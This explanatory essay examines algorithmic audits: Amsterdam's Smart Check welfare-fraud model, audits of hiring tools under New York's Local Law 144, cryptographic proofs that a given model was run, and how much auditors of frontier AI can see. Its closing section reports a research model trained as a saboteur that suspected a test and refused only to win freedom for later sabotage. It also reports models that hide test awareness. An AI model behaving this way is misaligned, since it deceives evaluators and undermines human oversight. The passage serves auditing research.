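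To correct the bias, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. In the city's tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

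The correction increased the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag parents. The city had not tested for differences between parents and other applicants and didn't notice the effect, which Lighthouse Reports found later. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing one characteristic would not guarantee fairness to people who combined several, such as migrant women.

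The reporters could check all this because the city was unusually open. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials immediately met a public records request for the code and documents, a process that had taken months or years in earlier investigations. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so the reporters wrote tests that the city ran on the real records, returning only totals. This let the reporters count errors for each group, but they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

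### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Before the results were in, the city had stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model judged applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias.

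The model probably flagged too many people because more than half the cases in its training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Anyone could see how the model had arrived at each score, but not why it made different mistakes with new applicants.

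The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, where it says that the model appeared to outperform the old method and reduced false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' account of the model's performance is better supported because they published the underlying counts. The model had replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no parallel results from caseworkers to compare it with.

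"Inconclusive" may be a fair verdict on bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, which is about 22% more. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A pilot of this size can reveal a large disparity but can't rule out a moderate one, and it is even less informative about small groups such as migrant women with children.

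Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* quotes the researcher Hilde Weerts as saying that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. A silent trial can reduce the harm. Amsterdam could have run the corrected model on new applications while caseworkers still made the decisions. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis alarm in a similar way, with its scores hidden from staff.

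### Who could stop the project

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. Earlier that month De Zwart had formally recommended stopping it, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The elected city council endorsed his decision the following April. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

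The alderman set the condition that the city be certain the model did not discriminate. No sample of applications can provide certainty, so Smart Check could not meet this burden of proof. The city did not apply the same standard to its caseworkers. Its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, and stopping the pilot meant returning to the caseworkers' judgments. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called that "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but has repeatedly postponed it.

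A stricter standard for the model can still be reasonable, because a single model applies the same mistake to every applicant and a city should have good evidence before replacing one flawed process with another. But the decision should have included a comparison with caseworkers, which the pilot's design made impossible.

The Participation Council had no power to stop the project. It gave its advice two months before the test that found bias against migrants, and the city treated that advice as a list of improvements. Elected members of the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, one of those members, said the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

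GGzE's clinicians also acted as advisers, but they had a stronger position than Amsterdam's welfare applicants. The data scientists needed the clinicians' cooperation because an alarm is useless if psychiatrists ignore it, whereas Amsterdam could score applicants without their cooperation. Practitioners can often refuse to use a model, but the people it scores have only as much power as an institution gives them. GGzE's patients had even less influence than Amsterdam's applicants, since Hummel and colleagues mention no patients among the people the team consulted.

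An institution can also take that power back. Amsterdam revoked the ordinance that had established the Participation Council, acting on a proposal dated 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the pilot ended (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city's rules for a successor body bar the council's former members from joining it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). There is no evidence that the council's advice on Smart Check was the reason. In 2026 the Hogeschool van Amsterdam, a university of applied sciences, presented a handbook with a method for involving residents in decisions throughout the development of city technology, including while a city can still decide not to build it.

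## Hiring software: audits the audited company pays for

Amsterdam paid Deloitte for its work on Smart Check, and companies that make or use hiring software usually choose and pay their outside auditors too. These reviews vary greatly in depth. In 2020 the American start-up pymetrics opened its source code and data to university researchers. Since July 2023 New York City has required some employers to commission a yearly audit that can consist of little more than dividing a few numbers.

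### The four-fifths rule

Both audits use the impact ratio, which compares how often a selection method chooses people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool recommends 80 of 200 male applicants and 60 of 200 female applicants. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method disadvantages a group even if it looks neutral. An employer can still defend the method by showing that the job requires it.

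The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. The ratio also doesn't depend on which members of a group the tool recommends. If a tool recommends the most capable 40% of men and a random 40% of women, its ratio is 1, even though it turns away many of the most capable women.

Small samples also make the ratio unreliable. With 50 men and 50 women, a tool that treated both alike would still produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time. With 1,000 of each, it would almost never do so.

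### An invited audit of pymetrics

pymetrics sells employers a way to choose which applicants to interview. An employer asks some of its best people in a role, usually 50 to 100 of them, to play twelve computer games adapted from psychological studies. The company then trains a model to tell their play apart from that of a sample of earlier players. Applicants play the same games. The model typically marks the top 30% as "Highly Recommended", the next 20% as "Recommended" and the rest as "Not Recommended".

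Each client gets its own model, so an audit of one would reveal little about the next. But pymetrics also promised to release any model only if it passed the four-fifths test on a separate group of players, usually more than 10,000, who had volunteered their gender and ethnicity. Auditors can verify a promise about procedure by reading code, even when the code doesn't determine what a particular model will do.

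Four computer scientists at Northeastern University did this in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe five questions they investigated:

1. Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly for the two genders and five ethnic groups that federal regulators define?
2. Do the models use gender or ethnicity as an input?
3. Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying corrupted data?
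4. Do safeguards stop a careless or malicious employee from releasing a biased model?
5. Could the way pymetrics prepares its data make the test misleading?

A contract signed in March 2020 fixed the scope, but the auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run. They spent a day with its staff and received internal manuals and eight notebooks, the files in which its data scientists build models. One notebook was blank and seven came from real client projects, including five from a random sample that pymetrics drew itself. One notebook came with all its data, so the auditors could retrain the model and experiment with it. They worked on a computer that pymetrics provided. At the end, they watched an employee build and release a model to check that the code they had read was the code in use.

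On the first two questions, the auditors found that the code calculated the ratio correctly and that the models did not use gender, ethnicity or obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. To answer the third, they imagined a dishonest client, for example one that had a single employee play the games 50 times and passed the results off as 50 people's. They could not produce a biased model without the code flagging it.

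On the fourth question, the auditors found that the software let a data scientist skip the fairness test and upload a biased model, because the production system did not repeat the test. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist had to review. The auditors considered this reasonable protection, since deliberate abuse would take two people. An automatic test at release would have been stronger.

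For the last question, the auditors studied missing data. When players skip part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. Some ethnic groups had more gaps than others, and groups often played differently, so this method could have made a biased model look fair. The auditors recalculated the ratios using other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed, even with a cut-off as high as the 80th percentile.

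The auditors could not directly check whether the people in the test group resembled real applicants. pymetrics' own study found no sign that some groups were less willing to state their ethnicity, but the auditors thought only research with job seekers could settle the matter. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed, including their assumption that the company was acting in good faith. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which praises the audit's depth, says auditors should generally not make that assumption.

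### Payment, publication and scope

The auditors considered working unpaid, but worried that this would exclude future auditors without other income and exploit the graduate students on the team. Instead, pymetrics paid the full amount as a grant to the university before it saw the results. The lead auditor also had to promise not to take a job with a competitor, according to Wilson's web page *Algorithm Audits*, which publishes the contract and the budget.

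The contract let the auditors publish whatever they found, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. The company could comment on drafts but not veto them. Only source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential. At pymetrics' request, the public version of the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits one section on how the company trains its models. The later academic paper has four pymetrics employees among its eight authors, though it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. Experts who read DNA software for defendants have had much less freedom to run the code and to describe what they saw.

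These terms protected the findings from pressure, but the company still had to agree to the audit's scope. The auditors promised not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups. They also did not examine whether the games measure real abilities or whether those abilities matter for the job, which they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation on the subject, and they urged the company to publish the results.

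This is a large omission. Someone rejected for how they played a game would first want to know whether the game had anything to do with the job, and a useless game could have passed every test in the audit. An occupational psychologist on the team could have examined the evidence if the contract had allowed it.

The audit also left out combinations of gender and ethnicity. Suppose a tool recommends these applicants:

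| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 200 |
| Black | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 85 of 200 |
| Total | 90 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 175 of 400 |

The ratio is 85/90, or 0.94, both for women compared with men and for Black applicants compared with white ones. But for Black women compared with the groups selected most often, it is 35/50, or 0.70. pymetrics was interested in testing such combinations but held back because federal regulators do not recognise them as categories, and choosing a less accurate model to satisfy a standard outside the regulations might have led to a legal dispute.

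### New York's compulsory audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its implementing rules allow an employer or employment agency to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must compare results across combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

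The audit requirement covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A company whose recruiters give a score and a CV equal weight therefore needs no audit.

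The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and during the audit must not have a job with the employer or vendor or a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor needs no licence.

If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates. If it only gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. That can conceal a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 2/18, or 0.11. By contrast, pymetrics tested its models at the cut-offs it normally used.

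The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 50,000 applicants, an excluded group could include nearly 1,000 people.

Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process, which can change the result. If women's selection rate is 0.85 times men's at both screening and interview, each stage passes the four-fifths test, but the whole process fails with a ratio of about 0.72.

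Missing data can also make an audit misleading. Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and the city does not let auditors guess. If a tool selects 30% of all female applicants but 40% of those who state their sex, the audit will report 40%. An employer without enough records of its own may be able to rely on data from other employers that use the tool, but if the vendor builds a separate model for each client, the combined figures may not describe any one model. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to automate these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list data reliability and the inclusion of all demographic groups among the main difficulties they met.

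This law also imposes no obligation when an audit finds a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

### Few audits, and few checks on them

Most employers have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, may not use such tools, or may have decided that the legal definition doesn't cover theirs. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the researchers named "null compliance".

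Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that balanced, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly recruiters choose without the tools, which the law does not measure.

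The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's helpline posing as complainants, and three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

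The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. This comparison excludes companies that published nothing. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

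The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak, because the department would be unlikely to find violations it rarely looked for. Rejected applicants can't make up for this by complaining, because they can't see how the tool treated everyone else. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, seek technical advice and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look for violators before receiving complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

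Since then the department has gained a more combative commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the city has given him more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In a speech in the autumn of 2026, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

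More staff should help the department catch errors in published audits. But it will still miss employers that publish nothing unless it also investigates them on its own initiative, which the law allows.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than the evidence supports. Critics accused HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, of doing this. HireVue hired the firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) and announced in January 2021, quoting the auditors, that its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reports that the audit covered only a test for people early in their careers, and that many critics called the announcement a publicity stunt.

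According to Brookings, ORCAA examined HireVue's documents about that one assessment and talked to staff and outside groups about possible improvements, but did not analyse the company's data or test its models. Brookings says HireVue then misrepresented the audit in its press release and required anyone who wanted to read the report to accept a nondisclosure agreement. The audit may still have helped HireVue improve its software, but it gave the public little reason to trust it.

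Brookings suggests that money explains part of the difference between the two audits. ORCAA depended on clients for its income, while the Northeastern researchers had university salaries. Two cases can't establish this, especially since pymetrics also offered far more access and had already written down a fairness procedure that outsiders could check. A company that expects to fail is unlikely to invite an audit like the one at pymetrics, so successful voluntary audits are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

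Even an auditor paid in advance has an incentive to be lenient, because it may hope for another contract. Auditors of frontier AI companies face the same pressure. In financial auditing, investors lose money when an auditor misses a fraud, so they have a reason to prefer strict auditors. Brookings gives the example of Ernst & Young, whose reputation suffered after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at the payments company Wirecard. Lenient audits of hiring software, however, mainly harm rejected applicants, who have no say in choosing the auditor and may never find out that they were harmed.

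### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to accredit auditors and set standards for their work. Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, a non-profit with a certification course for AI auditors. He called the reports on HireVue and pymetrics "a consulting gig", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). In his view, they weren't audits because there were no agreed standards. Brookings would require auditors to examine a representative sample of models, with unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models. Auditors would also have to be paid before delivering results and have no other financial ties to the client. Under such standards, HireVue's report might count only as a case study.

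But accreditation does not guarantee good audits. Ernst & Young's accountants were qualified and had detailed standards to follow. A standard can also require the wrong thing. An accredited auditor could calculate New York's median-based ratio correctly and still miss the disparity among the top 20 candidates. And if accreditation is expensive, it may exclude the academics and journalists who have the least reason to please a company.

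A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all audited companies pay into. Companies then couldn't reward lenient auditors with more work. But someone competent has to choose the auditors and check their reports, and New York's department found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. Assigned auditors might also get less help. The Northeastern team got a day of training, technical support and a live demonstration from pymetrics, but a company that didn't choose its auditor may hand over only what the law requires.

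Mandatory disclosure would make it harder to hide an unfavourable report or exaggerate a narrow one. New York already requires a summary, but its experience shows that publishing a low ratio may invite lawsuits, while an employer that decides it is exempt publishes nothing and takes little risk. The city could reduce the advantage of staying silent by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and explain any exemption it claims. This would create paperwork for many companies with nothing to report, but silence would itself be a violation, and a false declaration would be easier to punish than a missing one.

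Brookings also wants auditors to share legal liability when they negligently clear a discriminatory system, as accountants can when they miss a fraud. Liability would give auditors a reason to be strict even if it displeased the client. But a rejected applicant would first have to prove discrimination, which usually takes data about many other candidates. Auditors might also protect themselves by agreeing to examine even less. Liability would therefore work best if the law also set minimum requirements for what audits examine, including whether the tool predicts job performance.

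## Cryptographic proofs about code that stays secret

The auditors of pymetrics watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use. New York's DNA laboratory validated one version of its program and then used another. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposed using cryptography to check which program an organisation had used. The organisation would prove to outsiders, without showing them the program, that it had applied one fixed program to everybody.

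### Why disclosure may be neither sufficient nor necessary

Kroll and his co-authors argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. People can read a program and still miss what it does. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, sat in public code for two years. It came from a common programming mistake, but expert readers and commercial tools designed to find such mistakes missed it. Testing can't fully make up for this. Rice's theorem also rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given property, though programmers can design a particular program so that its properties are provable.

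Even someone who fully understands a program may wonder whether the authority used it in their case. Suppose a tax office publishes a program that picks one return in 100 at random for investigation. A taxpayer under investigation can't tell whether the program picked her or an official did, since the program could have picked anyone. An official could also rerun the program until it picked her, which would take about 100 attempts and almost no time.

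An organisation can prove particular facts about a program while keeping it secret, so disclosure may be unnecessary. This matters when publication would help tax evaders or expose private data. Kroll and colleagues most want organisations to prove "procedural regularity", which means that the organisation fixed its rule before it knew whose cases it would decide, and then applied that rule to all of them.

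### Commitments, proofs and seeds

A cryptographic commitment lets an organisation keep a program secret and later show that it has not swapped it for another. The organisation feeds the program and a long random number, called the opening key, into a public formula that returns a short string of characters, which it publishes. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the program, or find a different program and key that produce the same string. If a court later obtains the program and the key, it can recompute the string and check it against the published one.

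The key makes the cut-off harder to guess. If the lender's northern branch published a fingerprint of its income cut-off alone, a rival could calculate the fingerprints of 1,000, 2,000 and so on until the one for 25,000 matched. With the key mixed in, the rival would have to guess the key too.

A commitment alone doesn't stop an organisation from committing to nonsense or later refusing to reveal what it committed to. A zero-knowledge proof addresses both problems. The organisation commits separately to its rule, a person's data and the decision. It then proves that applying the rule to the data gives the decision, without revealing anything else about any of them.

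The usual way to check a hidden calculation is to turn its steps into equations and test them at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if someone falsely claims that two lines are identical, comparing them at one point chosen at random from a million will miss the error at most one time in a million. Real proof systems use more complicated curves and vastly more points, so cheating has almost no chance of success. The organisation also mixes random numbers into its answers so that they don't reveal the program. Checking can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique that reduces checking a sum of about a billion terms to 30 short rounds of questions and answers.

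A program that makes random choices, such as a lottery, can calculate them all from a single starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the seed can then repeat the run exactly, but whoever controls the seed controls the outcome. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend making the seed by combining numbers from several sources, such as one that the authority committed to in advance and one drawn at a public ceremony.

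### The visa lottery

Their main example is the US State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 residence visas a year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. The department puts applicants from each country in random order and takes a certain number from the top. Programming errors led it to announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the visas were a reward for secretly helping the American government.

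Publishing everything would not solve these problems. Applicants don't want others to know that they applied, and the software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a run. Kroll and colleagues would redesign the lottery. Here is a small version of their scheme, with five applicants and two visas:

1. Before applications open, the department publishes commitments to its program and to a secret number between 1 and 10, in this case 8.
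2. After applications close, it numbers the applicants from 1 to 5 and publishes a commitment to the list.
3. At a public ceremony, someone draws another number between 1 and 10, in this case 6. The program adds the two numbers and subtracts 10 if the total is above 10, so the seed is 4.
4. The program multiplies each applicant's number by the seed, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder. The two lowest remainders win.
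5. The department announces the winners and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program chose them from the committed list, using the committed number and the public draw.

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number × 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Remainder | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Applicants 3 and 1 win. Applicant 5 can check the proof on her own computer and confirm that the department followed its procedure, without learning who else applied. A real lottery would use a cryptographic formula instead of the multiplication.

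The order of the steps prevents cheating. An official who wanted applicant 5 to win would choose a seed of 9, which gives her a remainder of 1. But the department committed to the number 8 and the list of applicants before the draw, so it can't adjust the total or renumber the applicants afterwards.

The proof doesn't show that every applicant on the list is real. An official could add invented applicants and give a friend any visa that one of them won. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to methods from secure electronic voting that can rule out extra entries. They stress that designers must build in these tools from the start.

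### Audits of learned models

An organisation that uses a learned model has to commit to the weights, because the training code doesn't contain the decision rule. It can then prove an audit result about the committed model and accompany each later decision with a proof that refers to the same commitment. If it switched to another model after the audit, it could no longer produce valid proofs.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of such proofs for neural networks. Its protocol is called ZKAudit. A company commits to its training data and uses public randomness to fix the order in which the training program goes through them. It proves that it updated the weights correctly at each step, then commits to the final weights. Afterwards, a user can propose any question that a program could answer from the data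 and weights, such as whether the training images include close copies of a photographer's work. The company can publish the answer with a proof or refuse the question, as it surely would if asked for the training data.

The researchers tested small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The proofs require whole-number arithmetic, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on three sets of images.

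Some of the audits were cheap. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a film cost $0.42 for an estimate of its ranking within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point, because five times the precision takes about 25 times as many samples. A copyright check on a set of flower photographs cost $108. The most expensive audit, which trained the recommender twice to see how its suggestions would change, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit, but the comparison favors their method because their recommender was tiny.

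Proving how a large model was trained remains impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a network with 10 million weights. At that pace, 10,000 steps would take over three months, and large language models have thousands of times as many weights. The paper's own protocol leaves out training and proves only how well the finished model does on a test. The auditor chooses the measure before the company commits to its weights, and chooses the test texts only afterward.

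For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimated proving time is 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights adds about half an hour, but the company does this only once per model. The estimate is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations, so a complete audit could take longer. At 131 seconds per text, the 300 clean tests needed to put a 1% upper bound on a failure rate would take about 11 hours on one graphics processor, which is manageable for an audit.

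The auditor must choose the test texts last, because a model can pass a cryptographic audit on data its provider already knew and still do badly on fresh data (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*).

### Proving every answer

To show that it deployed the audited model, a company must also prove that this model produced its everyday outputs. Such proofs used to be very slow for language models. Ordinary AI chips work with short, imprecise numbers, while many proof systems need whole numbers about 256 binary digits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. With the same software on ordinary processors, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a version about six times as large, both with only 16 tokens of text.

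The table compares zkLLM (2024) and zkGPT (2025) with newer systems. Most of the figures come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that differences in hardware, precision and security prevent direct comparison. The last row is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic introduced in November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Its speed figure comes from Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

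| System | Weights in the model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | one graphics processor |
| zkGPT | 124 million | about 0.68 seconds | ordinary server |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 0.26 seconds (main operations) | one graphics processor |
| Attestable, a commercial system | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds | one newer graphics processor |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 0.009 seconds | one newer graphics processor |

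FlashProve was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token, so the total somewhat exaggerates FlashProve's lead, though the progress is still large. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and judged their cost far too high for commercial use with the largest models. Two months later, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model.

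A company could reduce that cost by committing to all its answers and then proving only a random sample picked by customers. Proving one in 100 would add roughly 70% to 95% to its computing costs. If the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, checking 100 randomly chosen answers would have about a 99% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95^100). Sampling would not satisfy a welfare claimant who wants proof about her own case, but the models that score claimants are often tiny by comparison. Amsterdam's had 15 inputs, so proving every decision should be far cheaper.

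Other methods are quicker but give weaker guarantees. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running an audit inside a protected part of a processor, which confirms to outsiders which model ran and under what test conditions. Users must then trust the chip's manufacturer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals those along one path through the network. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with 7 billion weights. But this method checks only part of the calculation and discloses some of the weights.

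### What a valid proof leaves open

Valid proofs can establish that the company ran the audit on the committed model, and that the same model produced every decision that comes with a proof. They don't cover decisions that come without a proof, so people need to know they should receive one. The commitment also has to include the deployment settings. Otherwise the lender's northern manager could add a margin of 10,000 to the cut-off without invalidating any proof about the model.

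Kroll and colleagues emphasise that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule. The lender's southern branch could prove that it applied its mistaken cut-off to everyone. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving other properties too, for example that a decision would have been the same if the person's gender were different. The program can make the decision twice, once with each gender, and prove that the results match. This would catch a rule that uses gender directly, but not one that uses a stand-in for it. UnitedHealth's health-risk score would have passed the same test for race, because race was not among its inputs.

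A proof also takes the inputs as given, so it would not reveal, for example, that a breath-testing device was badly calibrated. ZKAudit does not protect against manipulated training data. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a language model can run exactly as it should and still give a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues caution that their certificates are evidence about one stated measure on the chosen texts, not a general guarantee that a model is safe or fit for use.

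Some certificates cover a whole range of inputs rather than chosen tests, such as by proving that no small change to an image will alter the model's answer. Baluta (2026) found in *Azkaban* that earlier protocols of this kind had overlooked rounding errors, so they could certify a network that did not have the property. Someone independent has to review the statement being proved, because even a mathematically sound proof system may prove something slightly different from what people care about.

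Kroll and colleagues expect courts and regulators to open some commitments, because judging whether a rule is lawful may require seeing it. The commitment then guarantees that they are reading the right program. If Cybergenetics had committed to TrueAllele's code and proved each result against that commitment, Corey Pickett's experts could have confirmed that the code they were given had produced the evidence against him. But full access may not be enough for a learned model, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that inspection cannot always reveal behaviour a dishonest trainer has hidden.

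## Frontier AI models: how much auditors are allowed to see

Cryptography can prove which model a company ran, but not whether that model has learned to do something harmful. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models, and people use them to write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Yet Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a site for research on the inner workings of language models, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Anyone who wants to know whether a frontier model is safe has to rely on tests, records of how the company built it, or the company's word.

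AI companies largely decide how much outsiders can examine. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have only black-box access, while internal teams may have full white-box access. Competition is also making companies more secretive about their data and designs.

### Models that may recognise a test

Researchers could test the sepsis alarm by counting the cases it missed among a hospital's patients. Nobody can assemble a comparable set of cases for a model that people can ask anything, and some of its worst failures may occur only in rare situations that a tester has to imagine.

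A frontier model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a model they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. In a simulated emergency, an employee ordered it to release another AI model without authorisation. In the reasoning it wrote before replying, the model considered whether the order was a test and noted that refusing might win it more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

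Models don't always write such suspicions down. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate a model's internal activity into text, and reports that they can reveal awareness of a test that the model never mentions. *Natural language autoencoders* reports that NLAs detected this awareness in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. A working tool should find a low rate there, since ordinary users are rarely testing the model. But an auditor with only black-box access can't use NLAs.

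### The 2024 argument for more access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against purely black-box audits. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing which inputs to try. Training the model a little further can also reveal a dangerous ability that the developer suppressed.

Auditors who run black-box tests can also mistake the effect of a filter for the behavior of the model. If a filter blocks every recipe for a poison, the tests find no problem, but anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have documents and internal test results too, so that they would know where to look for problems and could trace them to their source.

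They based their argument on what earlier research had achieved with each kind of access, and did not compare auditors with different access to the same model. Later experiments have come closer to that comparison by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it.

### Searching for a planted objective

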